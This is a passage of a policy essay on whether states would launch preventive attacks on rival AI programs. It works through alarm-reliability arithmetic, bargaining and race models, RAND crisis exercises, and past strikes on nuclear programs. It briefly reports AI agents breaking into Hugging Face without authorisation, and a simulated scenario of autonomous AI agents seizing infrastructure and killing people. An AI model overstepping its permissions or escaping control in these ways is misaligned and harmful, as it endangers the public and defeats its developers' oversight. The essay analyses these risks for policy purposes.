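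In July, a Chinese analyst would have known of a skilled attack by an unknown party. By August, she would have had an American company's explanation that its software did it by accident, but a company that had been testing a weapon for its government might say the same. She could be fairly sure that the company had an unreleased model that was good at breaking into computers, and that it had failed to control the model. The first fact bears on the fear of domination and the second on the fear of losing control, but she could infer little from either about how close the model was to superintelligence.

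If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, China would have seen an attack on its AI industry coming from American computers. For at least some days, OpenAI could not have explained it, because OpenAI didn't know about the break-in. I think the most worrying thing about the episode is that such an accident could be mistaken for the sabotage each side already half expects from the other.

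News broke in late November that AI systems had produced new results on the codes that protect information. American and British officials also warned about unpublished discoveries.

A foreign government could have its own mathematicians check a published result, but not a discovery it knew about only from a warning.

This resembles the code-breaking report in the opening example, except that the news came from the rival itself. A government would warn its own people to change their codes quickly if it had learned to read other countries' messages, but also if it had only found a weakness and feared that someone else would exploit it. The warning therefore does little to show which is true. Either way, the sensible response for a state that fears for its codes is to change them, which is slow and expensive but threatens nobody.

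### What one alarm is worth

A single warning sign proves little when the thing it warns of is rare. Suppose 2 percent of the AI projects an agency watches are close to a dangerous capability, and its indicator flags 80 percent of those projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones, which would be very good by the standards of this field. Only about 14 percent of the flagged projects would actually be close to a dangerous capability.

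Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. The alarm sounds for 16 of the dangerous ones and 98 of the harmless ones. So a project that sets off the alarm has about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous (16 out of 114).

A second, independent alarm with the same error rates changes this a great deal. It would sound for about 13 of the 16 dangerous projects and 10 of the 98 harmless ones, which raises the chance to about 57 percent. In general,

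odds after the alarm = odds before × (rate of true alarms / rate of false alarms),

and each independent alarm here multiplies the odds by eight.

A second alarm is weaker evidence if it isn't independent of the first. If it only repeats the first, the chance that the project is dangerous stays at 14 percent, however official the second report looks. If the two alarms share most of their information, so that the second sounds for 95 percent of the dangerous projects that set off the first and 70 percent of the harmless ones, the chance rises only to 18 percent.

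Agencies can easily mistake evidence with a common origin for independent confirmation. An analyst collecting reports on the Hugging Face break-in could have filed dozens from several countries, most of which would have relied on OpenAI's own investigation. Similarly, one decision to build a data center produces chip orders, new buildings and higher power use, which may look like three separate signs. Analysts made this kind of mistake about Iraq's supposed weapons before the 2003 war.

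The answer also depends heavily on the starting estimate, which can't be based on past cases because no country has yet built a superintelligence. An agency that started at 10 percent instead of 2 would reach 47 percent after a single alarm, so two competent agencies could see the same evidence and give their leaders very different advice. After the progress of 2026, 2 percent may well be too low for the leading laboratories.

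A nervous agency may also start to accept weaker evidence, like Schelling's radar crews. If 2 percent of projects are dangerous, and the agency catches 95 percent of them but also raises false alarms on 30 percent of the harmless ones, then a project that sets off an alarm has only a 6 percent chance of being dangerous. A president who doesn't know that the standard has changed will take the alarm as seriously as earlier ones and overreact.

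In the first section's example, a state sure that its attack would work needed a probability above 40 percent to justify it, and one with an even chance of success needed 80 percent. One alarm meets neither threshold, and two independent alarms meet only the lower one. Even that overstates the case for attacking, because the thresholds apply to the chance that the rival will both get the capability and do serious harm with it. If the government thinks there is an even chance that a rival with the capability would do such harm, two alarms put that combined chance at about 28 percent, below both thresholds.

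### The time left to decide

A government with plenty of time could keep checking until it was sure. Whether it has that time depends on the rival's breakout time, the time a state needs to go from a tolerated level of AI to a dangerous one. An attack can prevent the danger only if

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time.

Suppose the breakout takes 30 weeks. The agency needs 12 weeks to notice that it has begun, and the attack takes 8 weeks to prepare and carry out, so leaders have 10 weeks to decide. If better algorithms shorten the breakout by about a quarter, to 22 weeks, the time to decide falls by four-fifths, to two weeks.

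Leaders can't speed up satellite detection or sabotage, but they can decide faster, so time pressure falls on the decision, the stage when mistakes get caught. Suppose an independent second check takes six weeks. A government that has had one alarm and has 10 weeks available can wait for the result. About four times in five, the second indicator will stay quiet, and the estimate will drop from 14 percent to 3.5 percent. With only two weeks available, the government has to act or hold back while the estimate is still 14 percent, even though the second check would probably have lowered it.

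A state could try to gain time in other ways. It could break into the rival's computers in advance, so that an attack would take days instead of weeks, but the rival might find the intruders and conclude that an attack was coming. It could respond to an earlier stage of the rival's work, when the evidence is weaker and harmless projects are more common. Or it could let officials or software attack without asking the leader, but this would remove the last person likely to object.

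Nobody knows how long an AI breakout would take. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections of months to years, while Arnold takes seriously the possibility of days or less. The published record suggests that detection can be slow. Four months passed between the first probing of Hugging Face and the public report of it, and Anthropic's August model stayed out of public view for about as long. Intelligence services may detect a breakout sooner than the public does, but they would still have to guess when it began, and a frightened government will tend to assume it began some time ago.

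If a rival's breakout takes less time than a government needs to detect it and act, an attack on warning will come too late. The government should stop planning for one and prepare to survive the rival's success instead. The danger is that it will decide to attack before there is anything to detect.

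## When attacking looks better than waiting, in models and simulated crises

Better intelligence would prevent attacks based on mistaken estimates, but two governments that understand each other perfectly can still go to war. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains how. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they might fight anyway is that the settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have good reason to break.

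The commitment problem is worst when one state is gaining power quickly. The rising state wants its rival to stay calm and may sincerely offer fair treatment in return. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court can hold it to the old terms. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large, fast shift in power can make bargaining fail even when neither side has any secrets.

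Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a promise about AI would be especially hard to believe. They imagine that the United States might gain overwhelming power from AI, and that its rivals fear "trampling", meaning that it would use that power to threaten their survival. Restraint that the United States shows today is weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody could stop it. A penalty for breaking its word that looks large now might look trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer. American leaders will also change, and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach.

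The fact that private companies build the models may not reduce the risk of escalation. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as influence over the countries around them. They value each year a tenth less than the year before, so holding it forever is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). One of them, the declining state, has a warning that its rival will soon have an AI that changes the military balance. If the declining state goes to war now, it wins with probability 0.6. After a year's wait, its chance of winning falls to 0.3 if the warning is true and stays at 0.6 if it is false. The winner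 keeps the whole stake for good, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by *c* whenever it happens.

Attacking now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − *c*, or 6 − *c*.

Waiting brings the declining state at most 1 this year, and only if the rising state gives up everything in dispute to keep the peace. From next year on, the rising state will offer only as much as its rival could get by fighting, because it has no reason to offer more. That is worth 3 − *c* if the warning is true and 6 − *c* if it is false. Neither amount can fall below zero, since nobody has to start a war that costs more than it brings. If *q* is the declining state's belief that the warning is true, waiting is worth at most

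1 + 0.9 × [*q* × max(0, 3 − *c*) + (1 − *q*) × max(0, 6 − *c*)].

With *c* = 2, attacking is worth 4. Waiting is worth 4.6 if the warning is false and 1.9 if it is true, which averages 4.6 − 2.7*q*. The state therefore attacks if it gives the warning more than about a 22 percent chance of being true. With *c* = 4, attacking is worth 2 and waiting is worth an average of 2.8 − 1.8*q*, so the threshold rises to about 44 percent.

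| Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting if the warning is false | Value of waiting if the warning is true | Belief needed to attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 1.9 | Above 22% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 | Above 44% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | Never attacks |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never attacks |

A war at the lowest of these costs would leave both states worse off than an equal split. Suppose it costs the rising state 2 as well, and both states know that the warning is true. Splitting the stake equally forever would give each state 5, while a war would leave the declining state with 4 and the rising state with 2. But a year later the declining state could get only 1 by fighting, so the rising state could cut the declining state's share from 0.5 a year to 0.1. The declining state knows this, so it attacks.

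In the earlier example of an agency watching 1,000 AI projects, a project that set off one alarm had a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that set off two independent alarms had a 57 percent chance. A government with one alarm would wait at every cost of war in the table, but with two it would attack if that cost were 2 or 4.

That comparison assumes a dangerous capability would certainly halve the declining state's chance of winning a war. If leaders think the capability has only a 50 percent chance of doing so, then after two alarms they would put the probability that their chance of winning will halve at about 28 percent. They would then attack if the losses from war were 2 but wait if they were 4.

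The risk of nuclear retaliation can easily push the expected loss from attacking above 5. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, ten times the whole stake, a 5 percent chance of it adds 5 to the expected loss. In this example, no warning, however reliable, would then justify an attack.

Patell and Guest divide the rival's fear into three beliefs: that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to dominate others. A rival that put each belief at 60 percent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put all three together at about 22 percent. That is almost exactly the threshold for attacking when the loss from war is set at 2. They therefore think even partly believable reassurance could be worth the effort. Washington would only have to lower Beijing's estimate a little, not convince it that the United States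 was harmless.

### Delay, patience and survival

The example favors the attacker because it assumes that a victory lasts forever. Real strikes on an AI program would probably only delay it. Suppose instead that a winner holds the stake only until its rival recovers, and that the rival then has the full advantage described in the warning. With *c* = 2, a state that was certain the warning was true would attack only if its victory would last at least nine years. If the victory would last five years, attacking would be worth about 0.8 and waiting 1.9.

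Few people expect bombed data centers to stay out of action for nine years. A shorter delay can still be worthwhile if the attacker loses little by causing it. A covert cyberattack that lost the same state 0.2 and delayed the shift in power by a year would be worth up to 4.4 to that state, more than either war or waiting, provided the rival didn't find out and retaliate. This is another reason to expect states to try sabotage before missile strikes.

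The declining state also has to decide before it learns whether the warning is true. If the shift took two years and the state learned the truth after one, it could wait that year and still fight at full strength. Whatever it believed about the warning, waiting would be worth up to 4.6, compared with 4 for attacking at once, so a rival could keep the peace for that year by conceding as little as 0.4. The extra year would remove the reason to attack immediately, but the state would still attack the next year if the warning proved true.

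The zero in the formula makes war less attractive, because it means the worst outcome of peace is losing the stake. A government that feared trampling would expect worse. Suppose its leaders think a true warning means their state will be destroyed next year with no chance to resist, and they count that as a loss of 5. Even if war costs 5, they will now attack if they think the warning has more than about a 17 percent chance of being true. One alarm would still not be enough, but two alarms that shared most of their information would be just enough, since they gave 18 percent in the earlier example.

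The rising state can also limit the coming shift in power, which the example treats as fixed, by slowing a program, sharing its results or deciding not to build the most alarming system. If it gains less strength, it has less need to make promises about how it will use that strength, which are hard to enforce later.

### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash give the fullest account of how these considerations apply to AGI. Their framework has four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes at length in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Each variable has a rough counterpart in the worked example.

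| What leaders have to judge | Counterpart in the worked example |
| --- | --- |
| How the balance of power is likely to shift | The fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and how soon it comes |
| How well different kinds of preventive attack would work | The chance of winning now, and how long a victory lasts |
| What those attacks would cost | *c* |
| Whether conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway | The low offers that the declining state expects after this year |

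The fourth judgment covers extortion as well as war, because a stronger rival might make excessive demands without fighting. The worked example assumes that the rival will make such demands, but two friendly countries could go through the same shift in power without either considering an attack.

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash also want data centers dispersed and hardened, which would make an attack less effective.

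After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Delaney's guesses imply a 42 percent chance of effective Chinese attacks on American AI, but the two views are compatible because his figure includes cyberattacks that might never lead to war. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of expert opinion on preventive conflict and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

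*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of the paper with a slightly different title, repeats a more surprising finding, that preventive attack appears more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The worked example suggests one explanation, which is that a state able to take almost everything by force has little reason to accept a year of concessions instead. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of winning now and a 60 percent chance later, and war costs 2, the drop in its chances is as large as before, but the threshold falls from 22 percent to 11, and a single alarm is enough to cross it.

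A country with a monopoly on AGI would also know what AGI can do, while a country that was behind would have to guess. But the monopolist might feel secure enough to leave its rivals alone, and nuclear weapons would still make attacking some of them very dangerous.

Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less willing to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on preventive action against AI programs, notes that not knowing what AGI will bring might make the pressure to attack especially strong. That uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Both effects are consistent with the thresholds, since a rough estimate of a 30 percent chance of danger is enough to favor attacking if the expected losses from war are small, but not if they are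 large.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a simpler reason to doubt that leaders would attack. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and either Washington or Beijing seems unlikely to fight a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. The paper adds that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control.

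That argument was stronger a year or two ago. The Communist Party's theory journal has warned of an "intelligence explosion", and an American president says he has discussed guardrails with Xi Jinping, so at least some officials now take the subject seriously. But they can do so without holding all the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider dangerous. For example, a leader can expect AI to be very powerful and still expect to catch up.

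According to Clark, government advisers who persuade leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping leaders ignorant is hardly safe either. Advisers can at least explain the limits of an attack along with the power of AI, because those limits are the best arguments for waiting.

### Games in which states race

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also model the race as a formal game between two countries. Each country chooses once whether to develop AGI at a careful baseline pace or to accelerate and spend less effort on reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gets a large prize, *A*, and the loser gets a smaller one, *B*, from using the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount, *d*, for the added danger,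 such as misuse or loss of control.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to *x*. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *d*.

As an invented example, suppose the prizes are 100 and 20 and *x* is 0.25. The left side is then 20. The table shows what one country can expect to get.

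| Cost of added danger | Its own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Careful | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the penalty for the added danger is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. When the penalty is 30, each country does what it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to be careful.

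Mistrust does so much damage in this game because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, so a country whose rival has already accelerated adds no danger by joining in. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If one accelerating country reduced each side's payoff by 30 and two reduced it by 60, a careful country facing a reckless rival would get 10 by staying careful and 0 by accelerating. Both countries would then choose to be careful even if they didn't trust each other.

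The game also assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. Suppose Beijing puts the cost at 30 and knows that Washington puts it at 10. Washington will accelerate no matter what Beijing does, so Beijing's best choice is to accelerate too, even though it expects the race to be very dangerous. The same would happen with the governments reversed, so one government that rates the danger low can be enough to start a race.

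In a longer version of the game, the countries choose their pace in every round until AGI arrives. Careful development can bring benefits before then, for example if useful products earn more than a rushed program does. With a danger cost of 10 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in any round, holding back is stable if it earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 10 more. A warning sign that leads governments to believe AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain when it matters most.

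None of this shows that either country would attack, since the players can only speed up or be careful. Conflict between great powers appears in the game only as one of the dangers included in *d*. The game helps explain how two countries might get into a frightening race, but it leaves out the choice between attacking and waiting that a frightened government would then face.

### Games in which states sabotage each other

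*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Philip Root (2026), models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate. In the version they play only once, though, each does better by choosing sabotage, so both do.

In Root's one-shot game, both countries carry out sabotage, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make most of it unnecessary.

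An example with invented numbers shows how concern about a rival's growth can produce this result. Suppose two countries will each grow by 10 if neither interferes, and sabotage takes 4 from the victim and 1 from the saboteur. If each cared only about its own growth, neither would attack. Now suppose each also dislikes its rival's growth half as much as it likes its own. Peace is then worth 5 to each (10 minus half of 10), but a country that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 6 (9 minus half of 6), so it attacks. If both attack, each gets 2.5, and neither gains by stopping alone because it would then get only 1.5.

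Sabotage is worthwhile in this example because each country wants to be ahead of its rival, not only to be rich. If each minded its rival's growth only a fifth as much as it valued its own, the damage would be worth 0.8 to the saboteur, which would still lose 1 by causing it and so end up worse off. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth therefore has little to gain from sabotaging a rival's laboratory, while one that expects AGI to decide which countries dominate others will care a great deal about relative position.

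Root then makes the game more realistic in stages, adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, and then the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only when he includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and systems that don't do what their makers intend.

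The two RAND studies reach different conclusions about repeated play. Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation, because a country that cheats loses the benefits of future restraint, while Root finds that it worsens the rivalry. Both findings can be correct for the games they come from. The threat of future punishment works if the players value the future, don't know which round will be the last and can detect cheating. But a covert saboteur may escape punishment because nobody notices, and a country that expects to win permanently may not care about later rounds.

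They agree that shared dangers, such as an AI that nobody controls, can make restraint the better choice for both countries.

### What players do in a simulated crisis

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players play key actors in the AI race, such as the American and Chinese governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that governments in the game that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The designers said this concern had been rising over time.

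In this game the trailing state sometimes attacks, while Burdette and Demelash consider an attack by a state with a monopoly more likely. The difference may arise because players accept from the start that transformative AI is possible and that someone is about to build it. A real government that was behind would first have to be convinced of this, and it would have more time than the players to consider alternatives to war.

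RAND studies the decision from inside one government in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the president's most senior national security advisers, and a facilitator runs the meeting as the national security adviser. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about the first year.

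*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to the problem of warning signs. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

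The players couldn't tell whether either technical claim was true. Many proposed investing more in American AI, loosening energy rules, or giving laboratories access to sensitive and even classified data. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required skipping the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

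People with the same briefing wanted opposite policies, which supports Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs are important. It is also worrying that the players most willing to risk a confrontation had the plans that left the least time to find a mistake in the intelligence.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions, which began in spring 2025, of a game in which players must respond to an attack without knowing who launched it. An unknown attacker has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible and are still spreading.

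The players' advice in the first part depended almost entirely on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An AI that nobody controls | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

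The players realized they couldn't do all of these at once. A government rushing forces toward Taiwan would find it very hard to ask Beijing to help shut down networks the same week. If it guessed wrong, it would confront the country whose help it needed most, and China might reasonably conclude that the Americans were using an accident as a pretext.

The players moved forces toward Taiwan because they expected China to attack there next, which made the move preemptive in the strict sense. A crisis that began with AI could therefore lead to a war over something else. Uncertainty about further cyberattacks also led players to act more aggressively, which is consistent with Schelling's arithmetic.

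They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a fast way to determine who owned an AI agent and whether an incident was an accident or a deliberate attack. The Hugging Face break-in raised both questions more than a year later.

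Other exercises showed similar gaps. In those described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), governments depended on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Another Day After AGI scenario dealt with biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists more intelligence and counterintelligence among the capabilities the United States might need.

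### From players to presidents

Girven describes the aim of the RAND exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they are much better suited to preparedness. They can reveal a question that nobody has prepared to answer or two plans that conflict, but they can't show how often a real president would order an attack. If the true rate were 20 percent, a set of ten sessions would still end without a single strike about one time in nine. Sessions that share a scenario and a designer are also weaker evidence than ten separate crises would be.

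Only 17 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency sessions were current or former government officials, including seven who had held or still held top posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The organizers looked for people who knew about AI, national security or both, which makes for a better discussion but makes the players less like a typical cabinet.

The format has other effects, and their combined influence is hard to judge. The players advise a president and don't have to give the order. They need no preparation, they choose among options the organizers drafted, and nobody dies if they are wrong, all of which might make them bolder than real advisers. But they also face no angry public and no generals insisting that the chance to act is about to disappear, which might make them calmer.

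Nobody in these RAND sessions plays a Chinese government that can respond on its own, so the exercises can't test the spiral Schelling worried about, in which each side's precautions frighten the other. They also can't test the commitment problem, because there is no opposing player whose promises the participants must decide whether to believe.

In one respect, the exercises may understate the risk of a mistaken confrontation. Participants in an event called "Day After AGI" will probably suspect a rogue AI fairly soon after a blackout in Los Angeles. Real officials have dealt with Chinese hacking for years and have never seen an AI do such a thing unprompted on that scale, so they might take much longer to consider that an AI was responsible.

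## What states did when a rival neared the bomb

Since the 1940s, leaders have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear weapons program, and unlike players in an exercise, they would have to live with the consequences. These programs are the closest historical match for a threatening AI program because they take years, much of the work can pass for civilian research, and a rival may believe it has to act before the program succeeds.

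### How often states attack first

Preemptive wars are rare. In a 1995 article, "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth", the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began mainly because one side expected the other to attack: World War I, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Israeli attack of 1967. One reason is that a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose other states' support. On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but they refused to strike first because they needed American support.

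Preventive wars seem to be much more common than preemptive ones. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts about 29 percent of the 79 major wars since Napoleon, or roughly 23, as one or the other. If only a handful of those were preemptive, most must have been preventive. Leaders usually have several reasons for going to war, so the estimate could range from 19 to 33 percent depending on how one classifies the cases.

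The best statistical evidence on nuclear programs comes from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), which covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The paper counts a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized one that never took place, asked another country for help with one, or argued for one in private.

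They also found three main factors that made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country with the program, and sharply different foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. That number has no everyday unit, but the plausible range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting very probably raises the risk, though the size of the increase is uncertain. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of attempts to repeat published research, another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure. This rules out a slip in the calculation, but the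 list of cases may still have gaps because governments don't announce every attack they consider.

The finding about retaliation can't show that leaders would ignore the risk of a nuclear response, because none of the targets in the data had nuclear weapons. Case histories also suggest that costs matter more than the statistics imply. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant in the 1980s, and that India called it off at the last minute. India held back in that decade partly because it feared international condemnation. A leader who plans a strike and then drops it is counted in the data as having seriously considered attacking, so the effect of costs that stop an attack late may not show up clearly.

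In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought several times. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The forecast looks wrong now, but the reasoning behind it has held up fairly well, since the bombing came after direct fighting had begun.

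It is less clear how the risk of attack changes as a state nears the bomb. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the closer a state gets to acquiring nuclear weapons, the more likely it is to be attacked. But in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer observes that states have struck nuclear sites when a rival's program was at an early stage, not when the rival was on the threshold of a weapon. Both can be right, because Sobek and colleagues looked at all kinds of armed conflict, not only strikes on nuclear sites. A country close to the bomb may clash more with its neighbors even though its nuclear sites are already too numerous or too well protected to bomb.

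The attacks that delayed a program also tended to come well before the danger was imminent. This is a problem for a government that wants to be sure before it attacks, because the evidence is weakest at that stage.

### What governments knew and what they got

| Case | What the government knew | Could the target hit back? | What happened to the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49** (no attack) | A bomb was coming, probably around 1953. | Yes, in Western Europe | First test in 1949 |
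| **United States and China, 1960–64** (no attack) | Some of the sites, but not which kind of bomb | Yes, against Taiwan and American bases | First test in 1964 |
| **Israel and Iraq, 1981** | Where the reactor was, but not how Iraq would use it | Weakly, since it was already fighting Iran | A slower technical route, but a far larger secret effort |
| **Israel and Syria, 2007** | The building was a reactor. | Yes, but it chose not to | Apparently ended |
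| **Stuxnet and Iran, about 2009–10** | The centrifuges' location, but not Iran's final aim | Yes, through cyberattacks | A short delay |
| **United States and Iraq, 2003** | Much less than it thought | Not against the American homeland | No program to stop |
| **Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26** | How much uranium Iran had, but no proof of a decision to build a bomb | Yes, with missiles | Heavy damage, with the uranium unaccounted for |

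### Holding back against Moscow and Beijing

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, and some Americans wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. Their idea never received serious consideration. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, attributes this mostly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

The United States faced practical obstacles too. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and didn't know where the main Soviet atomic sites were. A military study in May 1949 concluded that even an atomic campaign against Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. American officials also thought they had time. On July 1, 1949, the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. The CIA's error may have helped keep the peace by making the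 threat seem less urgent.

The United States came much closer to attacking China. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) showed from declassified documents that John F. Kennedy's administration did far more than discuss an attack. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviets would act against the Chinese program or accept American action, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. That September, Kennedy discussed a plan to fly 300 to 500 commandos from Taiwan to China's nuclear sites, and asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes. By December the American military chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed looking into a nuclear attack instead.

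American analysts also wrongly assumed that China would use plutonium for its first bomb, so they concentrated on a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou, which was really a plant for making nuclear fuel components. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which even a successful raid on Baotou would have left undamaged. American planes had photographed the Lanzhou plant in 1959, but analysts concluded in an early 1964 study that it was incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, when it had already produced its first bomb-grade uranium.

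The same assumption led CIA analysts to misjudge when China would test its bomb. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower that could be ready within two months. The analysts still expected the test after the end of the year, because they thought China didn't have enough plutonium. On October 15, the day before the test, they changed their estimate to "sometime within the next six to eight months."

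An analysis of how much harm a Chinese bomb would do influenced the decision to hold back more than better information about the program, which had little effect. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia and that China would use its new status cautiously. He also estimated that an attack would delay the program by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

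On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided that letting China test was better than an unprovoked attack, and he agreed the same day. They would reconsider an attack if war broke out for other reasons. An election was weeks away, which surely encouraged restraint. A last attempt to interest Moscow failed. Burr and Richelson judge that Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious China proved far more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Kennedy had explored the use of force without a thorough study of what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson did not finish one until April 1964, about five months after Kennedy's death. This history makes Stokes's proposal that American officials rehearse for a Chinese AGI look better, provided that someone in the rehearsal is assigned to ask what happens if they do nothing.

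### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel tried to stop Iraq's nuclear program with sabotage before it resorted to bombing. In April 1979 its agents damaged the cores of two reactors that a French company was preparing to ship, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. When the larger reactor, at a site called Osirak, was nearly ready anyway, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in less than two minutes on June 7, 1981.

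The Osiraq reactor's purpose and capacity were in doubt. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced in a year differed by a factor of eight. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, so the estimates imply very different amounts of time to react.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kilograms |
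| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | About 7 months |

All four assume that Iraq could have made the plutonium without anyone stopping it. Reiter thinks this very unlikely. Secretly producing enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians were in the building every day. France could have ended the attempt by cutting off the fuel.

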